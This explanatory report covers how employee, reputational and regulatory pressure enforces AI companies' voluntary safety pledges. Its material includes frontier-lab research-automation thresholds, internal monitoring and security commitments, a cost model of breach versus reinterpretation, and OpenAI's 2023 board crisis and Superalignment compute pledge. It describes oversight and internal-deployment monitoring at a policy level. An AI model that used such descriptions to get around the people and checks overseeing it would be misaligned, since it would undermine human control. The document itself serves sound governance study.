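# Reputational, employee and regulatory pressure as informal enforcement of AI safety pledges

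## The promises, and who can make breaking them costly

Informal enforcement of AI safety pledges means that an AI company faces consequences for going back on a public promise, even though no court or regulator has ordered them. Those consequences come from the company's own staff, the press and public, its customers, and government officials. A pledge here is any public written promise by an AI company about its own conduct, whether or not a law backs it, such as a promise to add safeguards to a model before release, or to slow or stop its work. The company can usually rewrite its pledge, so much of the pledge's force depends on how these groups react.

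Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) have all made pledges that apply when AI begins to do AI research. AI systems already help build their successors, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. If that help speeds up progress sharply, new dangers could appear faster than the companies can test for them. Each company has therefore set its own research-automation threshold, the point where AI does enough of the research to cause such a speed-up, and has written down what it will do when AI reaches that point.

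### How a safety framework works

These thresholds appear in safety frameworks, the published policies in which companies link levels of AI capability to the safeguards they say they will have in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how these if-then promises work. If a model gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, OpenAI promises to tighten security around the model and to have defences against misuse in place before outsiders get access. A model below the threshold triggers neither requirement, so the company can keep working at full speed until its tests show a danger.

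OpenAI calls this level High. The next level up, Critical, covers abilities that would create a kind of threat with no ready precedent. A High model needs its full safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The harms in question are thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

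### What the companies promise about automated research

OpenAI sets its High threshold for AI research at a model that helps as much as giving each of its researchers "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. The only safeguard it lists for that level is security controls. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research. A model meets it by providing an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, or by producing a generation's worth of improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives the example of a generation in four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

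At Critical, OpenAI promises to "halt further development". This is the plainest promise to stop that any of the three companies makes about automated research, though it has limits. The halt lasts until OpenAI has *specified* safeguards and security controls that would meet its Critical standard, and specifying a safeguard is less than building it. (Elsewhere in the framework OpenAI does require safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.)

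There is also an escape clause that lets a company relax its safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without similar ones. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's April 2025 update made it possible to release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

An online essay, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the threshold is too permissive and impossible to measure. It proposes a halt once models reach a two-month "time horizon", with an independent body deciding when they have. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines the time horizon as the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The objection about measurement seems right for the first of OpenAI's signs, since the threshold comes with no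 stated test for a superhuman research scientist. The speed sign is easier to measure, but it can be confirmed only after several months of research at five times the old pace.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, has a lower bar on speed and a weaker promise attached. Anthropic will treat its threshold as met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the second, AI progress accelerates dramatically, which Anthropic spells out in several conditions:

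- The company must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress, compared with both the rate it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- The trend must look likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

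Doubling here means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling that pace would mean a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 in a single year. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this, because twice the input to research need not produce twice the progress.

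Once the threshold is met, Anthropic promises to pursue ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI-development activity, and use AI to search the logs for threats. It calls this level of monitoring "eyes on everything". It also promises systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, better in-house attempts to break its safeguards, and public reports on all this, reviewed by at least one outside expert. None of these promises requires Anthropic to halt development. The policy also contains more demanding safety standards, but Anthropic offers them as recommendations for the whole industry and writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

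In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparably capable model, it will delay as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level of capability can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until its own precautions catch up. Neither case covers a close race against careless competitors. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances, and concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either of the two cases applies.

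The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets two capability levels for AI research. A model reaches the lower level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the higher level when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The main responses are security against theft of the model, which is stricter at the higher level, and a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind extends that review to large-scale use of such models inside the company. It makes no promise comparable to OpenAI's to halt development. It presents its security levels as recommendations for the industry as a whole, arguing that one company's precautions achieve little if others do not match them.

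Anthropic's threshold for speed is a doubling, and OpenAI's is a fivefold gain. The companies measure from different baselines, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the firmest promise to stop seems to be attached to the threshold that a company would reach last.

### Who decides, and who can change the text

Each company decides for itself whether it has reached its threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final judgement on risk and on any plans that follow. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, learn of the decision afterwards. The decision needs their approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the danger anyway. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations,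 the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amendment to its share-sale prospectus that it had met its research-automation threshold. It based this judgement on its expectations for future models and its general pace of progress, not on observations of current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. On 9 November, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because an expected doubling is enough under the RSP. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

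Outsiders had been able to check part of the evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted version, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been met at that point. With so thin a margin, the ruling depends heavily on the judgement of whoever makes it. Readers cannot repeat METR's assessment because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.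 Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers.

OpenAI has made its own ruling on cybersecurity. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought the company might already have passed its Critical threshold. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a forthcoming model called Astra might meet the cybersecurity threshold, and on 1 September it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did. The experts could argue publicly that the promise had taken effect, but only OpenAI could make the designation.

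The companies also control the wording. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, but doesn't have to give notice before then. It has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The latest, version 3.4 of July 2026, revised the research-automation threshold, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. More changes are likely, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a forthcoming policy on the speed of research.

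OpenAI's text dates from April 2025, and the company was still applying it to Astra in September 2026. Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for documenting the safety of training runs as still in progress.

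A company that no longer wants to do what it promised can therefore go about it in different ways, which outsiders tend to judge differently:

- **Breach** is acting against a pledge while it is still in force. A company that has promised to halt at a threshold, concludes that it has reached the threshold, and carries on training has committed one.
- **Revision** is openly changing or withdrawing a pledge before acting against its old text. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026 is an example.
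- **Reinterpretation** is keeping the text but reading it so that it does not apply. A company ten weeks into a fivefold speed-up might decide that ten weeks is not yet "several months".

Reinterpretation is probably the hardest of these for an outsider to prove, because the document stays the same and the dispute is over the facts or the meaning of a phrase. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer's job includes making judgement calls about what the policy means.

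### Who can impose costs

Staff can put the most direct pressure on a company. They can leave, taking skills and knowledge that are hard to replace. They can also stay and object, which takes up managers' time and weakens their authority, or disclose what they know so that others can act on it. Anthropic's policy gives them some means to object or disclose. At least 200 employees see the unredacted risk reports, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of an employer, to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

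The press, the public and customers can withdraw their trust. A company that sells subscriptions and business contracts can lose revenue as a result, and a poor reputation also makes hiring harder. Anthropic counts on this kind of pressure to some extent, since it wants the judgements of its outside reviewers to "carry significant weight" with the public and its own staff.

Officials can withdraw goodwill, and a company may then lose government contracts or a sympathetic hearing when they write rules. They can also pass laws that turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty, at which point enforcement is no longer informal. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish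 a safety framework and follow it.

All of these groups need to know what a company is doing before they can react, and automated research makes that difficult because it happens largely through internal deployment. This is a company's use of a model for its own work before or without public release, as when engineers at Anthropic use an unreleased Claude model to help build the next one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release, with its own testing and monitoring. Customers and journalists can test a released model, but they learn about an internal one only from the company, its reviewers or a leak. Under the RSP, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses research-automation risks significantly beyond those it has already analysed publicly.

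## Why a written promise might bind a company that can rewrite it

*Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published by METR (then called ARC Evals) the same month as Anthropic's first RSP, argued that other AI companies should adopt similar policies, including a commitment to pause if their protections fell behind their AI's capabilities. But METR expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI", and a month later it edited the passage because readers worried that it was offering RSPs as a substitute for regulation. Supporters of RSPs still thought the promises worth publishing, partly because a written commitment makes it easier for others to object when a company breaks it.

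### The case for writing it down

METR said a good policy should cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Under accountability, it asked how a company would let others verify that it was keeping its commitments, or notice if it wasn't, and how it would avoid rushed or opaque changes to the policy. METR's summary gives no outsider the power to overrule the company, so the scheme depends heavily on people noticing a lapse and caring about it.

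Paul Christiano shaped much of METR's thinking on the subject and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he argued that a public policy gives outsiders "a focal point for debate and for pressure to improve". Critics of a company that promises only to be careful must first argue about what "careful" means, but if the company has named a test result and a response, they can check whether the response followed. Christiano also thought it healthy for developers to claim publicly that they were acting responsibly, because critics could then attack them if they couldn't defend the claim.

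Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the argument about staff in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a dialogue with Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Greenblatt said that he wanted written policies partly because they make it easier for people inside a company to object or blow the whistle. A manager can overrule an engineer who only feels that a launch is premature. But if the launch contradicts a policy that the board approved, the engineer can point to the relevant sentence, and colleagues can see the contradiction even if they don't share the engineer's views on risk.

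Greenblatt also suggested that staff write down in advance the conditions under which they would "loudly quit", and perhaps share them with like-minded colleagues. The worry was that people otherwise get used to each small retreat, or stay because they hope to have more influence later. Greenblatt thought that a published policy makes it costlier for a company to backslide, and saw this as mostly a benefit. (Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR with the framing, has also described embarrassment as an incentive.)

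Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped to draft the company's policy, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should press companies to write that condition into their policies. Companies would promise to stop building more powerful models when tests showed certain abilities, and to resume only after meeting safety targets. Governments would then turn the system into law. Hubinger thought governments were good at stepping in when 80% of an industry has accepted a standard and the rest are going ahead without it.

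His post also explains why a company might sign at all. The strictest conditions apply only to future models, and companies give up potential future value more readily than value they already have. This makes the promise easy to obtain, but most of the sacrifice comes only later, when the company has a valuable model and can amend the text.

### The case against, and the case for law

Habryka objected that describing honestly what a company's leaders expect to do conflicts with binding them to it, because leaders who cannot back out without embarrassment have a reason to promise very little. He called Anthropic's 2023 policy a big IOU because it left the standards for more dangerous systems, at a level called ASL-4, to be written later. Greenblatt put the chance that Anthropic would write ASL-4 tests and some specific safeguards within two years at perhaps 60%, provided that its models had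 not reached the level below by then, and Habryka roughly agreed. Habryka was bothered by the other 40%, in which the policy would have quietened the company's critics in exchange for nothing. At the start of 2025, a commenter on Hubinger's post noted that Anthropic had still not added the ASL-4 requirements.

Habryka also doubted that the people best placed to object would still be free to do so when a company broke its word. He said that most people working on AI safety already had jobs at AI companies, and he expected more and more careers to depend on good relations with those companies, so safety workers might have too much to lose by objecting. Greenblatt was less worried, and expected Anthropic's trust, METR and some of Anthropic's own staff to hold the company to account.

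In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Siméon Campos (writing as simeon_c, 2023) argued that the policies lacked basic parts of ordinary risk management and let companies oversell and underdeliver. Campos proposed calling them "Voluntary Safety Commitments" so that nobody would mistake them for more. Even Christiano thought the amendment process was a weak point, and considered the board's approval much better than nothing but not a replacement for effective independent oversight.

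METR had itself recommended that companies include an escape clause, because it feared that cautious developers would slow down while careless ones raced ahead. A company could use the clause if it thought its rivals' continued progress was unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. Having to admit this would discourage a company from using the clause, so a clause that requires no such admission provides much less restraint.

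Voluntary policies may also have uses that depend less on whether a company would keep its promise under strain. METR described them as a testbed for later rules, which would give regulators tested procedures and experienced people to hire. Christiano expected them to provide information that could justify regulation. Looking back on the dialogue, Greenblatt wished he had said that companies "probably won't actually pause unilaterally", and that the hope for voluntary policies therefore lies in building consensus or encouraging work on safeguards. The commenter on Hubinger's post similarly concluded that such policies might be "pauses done right" only if regulation backed them. Hubinger replied that government action had always been the second step of his plan.

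Later events give this view some support, since lawmakers did build on company frameworks. Under this view, a company's critics would need to defend the text only until legislators had copied it, but they would also have to worry about legislators copying a weak version.

### Four choices

A simple model helps show where these people disagree. Suppose a promise has become burdensome, and the company can keep it, breach it quietly, reinterpret it or revise it openly. Let G be the company's gain from escaping the promise, such as revenue and a lead over competitors that it would otherwise give up. If keeping the promise would also prevent an accident, G is smaller by the amount the company would have lost in that accident.

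Each escape has a price:

- A quiet breach costs the company something only if people find out. The expected cost is p × L, where p is the chance of being caught and L is the total loss that follows in talent, trust and official goodwill.
- The expected cost of reinterpretation is the chance that critics persuade others that the company's reading is wrong, multiplied by a loss that is probably smaller than L, because the company can plead an honest disagreement.
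- Revision happens in public, so its cost is close to certain. The loss may still be modest, because the company has deceived nobody and can give its reasons.

A company that looks only at these costs keeps its promise if G is smaller than the cheapest escape:

G < min(cost of breach, cost of reinterpretation, cost of revision)

Suppose a company has promised to finish certain safeguards before it launches a model, and finds that doing so would delay the launch by six weeks. Each week of delay costs $50 million (all figures here are invented). If the company secretly broke its promise and people found out, it would lose $400 million because employees would leave and hiring would be harder, $500 million in customer business, and $300 million in government work and goodwill, for a total of $1.2 billion.

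| Choice | Calculation (invented figures) | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the promise | 6 weeks × $50 million | $300 million |
| Breach it quietly | 30% chance × $1,200 million | $360 million |
| Reinterpret it | 40% chance × $500 million | $200 million |
| Revise it openly | certain loss | $250 million |

The company reinterprets its promise and ends up $100 million better off than if it had waited. Better protection for whistleblowers would not change this, even if it raised the chance of exposing a secret breach from 30% to 90%, because the company would not have chosen a secret breach anyway.

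Now suppose the company had defined its terms precisely and given an outside reviewer access, so that critics of a strained reading would win 80% of the time. Reinterpreting the promise would then cost $400 million, so the company would revise it instead, for $250 million. It would keep its word only if revision also cost more than the $300 million delay. That would happen if staff made clear that they would treat a last-minute rewrite much like a broken promise, and this raised the cost of revision to $350 million.

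The length of the delay matters as much as the pressure. With the original figures, the company would have waited three weeks, at a cost of $150 million, even if nobody had made the promise harder to escape. The same penalties can therefore be enough to make a company keep a cheap promise but not an expensive one, which is the difficulty with promises about automated research.

In effect, Christiano and Greenblatt were arguing that a written commitment is harder to escape, because staff can recognise a breach more easily and outsiders can compare the old text with the new one. Habryka's reply amounts to saying that the company foresees this when it drafts the policy, and leaves the important terms vague so that it can easily reinterpret them. Both effects are likely real, so a pledge's precision is probably a better guide to its force than how solemn it sounds.

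The model leaves out managers who would keep a promise because they made it, or because they fear the danger themselves. It also assumes the company knows what it would lose by breaking the promise, when leaders may badly misjudge how their staff will react.

### When reputation works

Economists have studied a similar problem in ordinary trade, where a seller can promise high quality and deliver something worse. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when such a seller stays honest if no court will enforce the promise. They assumed that managers care only about wealth and that buyers cannot check quality before they buy. They also assumed that if the firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period and never again buys high-quality goods from the firm.

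Even this turns out not to be enough. An honest firm earns some profit in each period, which Klein and Leffler call QR₂, above what it could recover by leaving the business. At a discount rate of r per period, that stream is worth QR₂/r today. A firm that cheats earns a larger profit, QR₃, but only once, and its present value is QR₃/(1 + r). The firm stays honest only if the stream is worth more than the single gain, which rearranges to:

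QR₃/QR₂ < (1 + r)/r

At a discount rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 1.05/0.05 = 21, so cheating is profitable only if it brings in at least 21 periods' worth of honest profit. At a rate of 50%, the figure is 3. If competition has pushed prices down until honest firms earn no such profit, a firm has nothing to lose and always cheats. Buyers realise this and refuse to pay for quality they cannot verify. Klein and Leffler conclude that customers must pay a premium above the competitive price, which gives the firm a future income worth protecting. Spending that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the business, such as advertising, also helps show buyers that it has something at stake.

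This suggests that reputation restrains an AI company most when the company expects large profits for a long time, and least when it is struggling or thinks one decision will settle its future. The model's assumption about detection fits AI companies poorly, because outsiders may never learn that a company has broken a promise about internal deployment. Klein and Leffler note that the premium has to be higher if word spreads imperfectly or if new customers arrive who don't know the seller's past. In their model the victim is also the buyer, who can punish the seller by going elsewhere, whereas a safety pledge mostly protects people who buy nothing from the company.

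### When the victims are not customers

Pollution is a closer match in this respect, since the people who breathe or drink it are often not the polluter's customers. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) compares the market value companies lost after violations with what the law made them pay. Any loss beyond that amount is an estimate of the damage to their reputation.

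According to Mirova's summary for investors, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* studied 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, 148 of which had documented fines. It measured abnormal returns, meaning share-price movements beyond those expected, over two days around the first press report. Initial allegations cut share values by 1.69% on average and formal charges by 1.58%. In the cases with data on penalties, the mean fine or damages award was $13.2 million and the mean cleanup or compliance cost was $93.6 million. Those costs averaged 2.26% of a company's market value, while its shares lost 0.62%.

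On average, the legal costs more than accounted for the loss. When Karpoff and colleagues left out cases that first reached the press at settlement, about a fifth of the loss appeared to be reputational, but that share was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Losses were larger when fines were larger, but the type of harm made no clear difference. By contrast, Mirova reports that the same researchers had earlier attributed over 90% of the penalty for fraud to lost reputation. The victims of fraud deal with the company and can stop doing so.

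Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the original result and then repeated the analysis with more recent cases. Share prices fell by less than in the original sample, and the reputational penalty was again insignificant on average. The original sample came from a single newspaper and ended before social media, so one might have expected reputation to matter more in the recent cases.

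This suggests that public anger alone may not make an AI company keep a promise that protects strangers. Unlike a chemical spill, though, a broken pledge may also let down employees who took a job because of it, perhaps turning down a rival's offer. They deal with the company directly and didn't get what it promised them, so their position is closer to that of a defrauded customer than to that of a neighbour downstream. If the pattern in the share-price studies holds here, staff should be able to impose larger losses on the company than the general public can, and customers should react mainly when they think the breach makes the product worse for them.

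Companies' efforts to repair their image fit this reading. Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues, in *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, classified 21,932 press releases from before and after major violations. After serious misconduct, companies took more steps to improve their reputation, but these steps typically did nothing for the people the violation had affected. Companies aimed them at consumers and, after environmental violations, also at employees and shareholders.

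### Responsible Care

Responsible Care, a programme that the US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched in October 1989, provides the direct test of a voluntary safety code that this research lacks. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, a decade in which the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so each company had reason to worry about the conduct of the rest.

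All of the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes told companies what kinds of procedures to have, but each company set its own targets. For example, a member had to reduce its waste but could choose by how much. Every year it assessed its own progress and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside had to check the report, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association considered embarrassment its most effective tool, and ran meetings where leading companies could put pressure on laggards.

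King and Lenox tested two predictions. The first was that shame, shared norms and the exchange of good practice would improve behaviour without formal penalties. The second was that poor performers would join for appearances and use membership as a "smoke screen" to look like everyone else. The results favoured the second. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the research covered about 1,500 companies and found that members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than the industry as a whole. Lenox told the newspaper that the industry was getting cleaner overall, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Outside pressure therefore seems to have improved chemical companies' behaviour, even though the code did not.

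Such comparisons are difficult because companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members from the start. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this using data from 1988 to 2001 on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) place both studies among those that found voluntary programmes counterproductive at worst, but note that other researchers, using other data, argue with equal conviction that such programmes reduce pollution.

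Responsible Care became stricter in 2005, when it began requiring independent certification of every participant, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that reforms to the programme seemed to have had a positive effect, and that participants had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste.

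AI safety frameworks share some of the programme's original weaknesses, since each company writes its own standard and judges whether it has met it. But the leading AI companies are few and well known, so one of them can't go unnoticed among 180 members, and some of their thresholds are far more specific than an instruction to reduce waste. The nuclear industry suggests that possible referral to a regulator with legal powers might also help, by making peer pressure more persuasive. King and Lenox note that the industry's self-regulatory body twice passed its own findings about a member to the government regulator, which carried out inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

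King also reported that Responsible Care had raised the share prices of chemical companies by making the public less worried about chemical production. Habryka feared something similar from AI pledges. If a pledge reassures people who would otherwise press for safeguards, the company benefits as soon as it publishes the pledge, possibly years before it has to give anything up to keep the promise.

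## OpenAI in 2023 and 2024: a staff revolt, a compute promise and exit agreements

OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 that employees can threaten an AI company with the loss of nearly its whole workforce. On Friday 17 November, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that by the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, unless the directors holding out resigned and reversed the decision. According to Mobile World Live, the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, reportedly signed the letter too, although he had voted for the dismissal.

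Altman was back in charge within days. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that Sutskever and several other directors involved in the dismissal stepped down from the board.

Many employees held equity in OpenAI, which would probably have lost most of its value if nearly everyone had left. The Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Willison quotes, later wrote that a departing employee's holding was "likely worth millions of dollars". Their jobs were safer because Microsoft had offered every employee a place in a new research unit under Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, according to the letter as reported in City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns*. Signing was therefore fairly safe, whereas an employee who sided with the board risked being left with 22 colleagues.

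Staff had help in winning this. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that investors were also trying to bring Altman back, and that Microsoft had signalled it would not object. But Microsoft's offer seriously threatened the board only because so many employees seemed willing to accept it.

The revolt did not enforce a safety pledge. If anything, it weakened a safeguard, since OpenAI had given its board the power to dismiss the chief executive partly so that someone could put safety ahead of profit. The directors who tried to remove Altman alleged that he had misrepresented facts and deceived them about safety protocols, according to Tech Brew. Fortune (2025) quotes Sutskever as doubting that Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can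 do most economically valuable work.)

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the removal of three safety-focused directors "sort of sealed the deal". Many of the staff who signed the letter may have cared about safety but thought that the board had handled the dismissal badly, which was the letter's main complaint. Still, employees can enforce a safety pledge only if it matters to most of them, or at least to a group that the company can't easily replace.

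### A fifth of the compute

OpenAI had made a pledge of this kind four months before the revolt. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, which is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The team wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of compute, the capacity of the chips that train and run AI. The company gave itself four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem. Leike tweeted that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

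OpenAI didn't say how it would spread the promised compute over the four years. One person familiar with the team's work told Kahn that even the team never found out, and listed some possibilities. The table below shows what each would amount to, counting one year's use of all the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 as 100%.

| Possible meaning | Each of the first three years | Fourth year | Total |
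| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% every year | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 5% every year | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Most of it at the end | 1–2% | 14–17% | 20% |

The most generous reading gives safety research four times as much compute as the others. Under every reading, the promised amount becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grows, because OpenAI promised a share of what it had in July 2023. If its total compute later increased fivefold, a fifth of the old amount would be 4% of the new total.

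About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter. Teams could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews, but senior managers routinely rejected the Superalignment team's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

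Tech Brew reports that a 2026 investigation by The New Yorker put the team's share of compute at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. If that figure has the same base as the promise, it is consistent with reading the promise as allowing most of the compute to come at the end. OpenAI could then argue that it has until July 2027 to deliver, but that would be a strained defence of how it treated this team, which it dissolved after ten months.

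The November revolt may have made the shortage worse. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute declined afterwards, though another said the team had struggled from the start. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, and the sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to secure its compute.

Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, writing that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Leike resigned the same week, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members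 that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said that safety work should rely heavily on testing the models OpenAI was actually developing. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considered the possible benefits of moving safety researchers into the wider research division, though he accepted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was less charitable. It compared the episode with earlier ones at Meta and Google, and described a pattern in which a company breaks up a critical team and announces that the team's work is now everyone's responsibility.

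### Whether OpenAI restored the promise

In a letter of 22 July 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour its 20% commitment (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to, what percentage it was dedicating to safety research instead.

OpenAI replied in a letter that it would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). It also maintained that the commitment had always applied to safety work across the company, not to a single team.

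The original announcement partly supports this. It called the Superalignment team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but said many teams were expected to contribute. However, it dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and described making current products such as ChatGPT safer as separate, existing work. "Safety-related research" could cover both, so OpenAI's answer looks like a reinterpretation of the pledge that kept the number but widened what could count towards it.

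It's hard to call this a restoration, because OpenAI did not bring the team back and doesn't appear to have published figures that would let outsiders check how much of the 20% it has spent. The safety and security committee it set up in May 2024 to make recommendations on its projects may be useful, but that is different from providing the promised compute. When The New Yorker later asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, a representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing", according to Tech Brew.

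### What the departures cost

Kokotajlo estimated that by August 2024, about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were still there. Those who had left included the co-founder John Schulman and researchers such as Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. This is one former employee's estimate, and it excludes people working on the safety of existing products. Goldman notes that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could continue similar work.

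Losing about 14 of 30 people is serious for a research group, but 14 is less than 2% of the staff OpenAI had in November 2023. The departures were also spread over months. Kokotajlo said they had not been coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up". OpenAI never had to choose between a policy and its whole workforce, as the board had during the staff revolt.

Leike and Schulman left OpenAI for a competitor, Anthropic, and Sutskever founded his own company. Earlier departures suggest that such losses can do serious harm in the long run. Dario and Daniela Amodei left in 2020, and Dario co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's strongest rivals. Goldman also points out that AGI safety researchers developed some of the most effective ways of controlling today's language models. OpenAI may therefore have lost people who would have made its products better.

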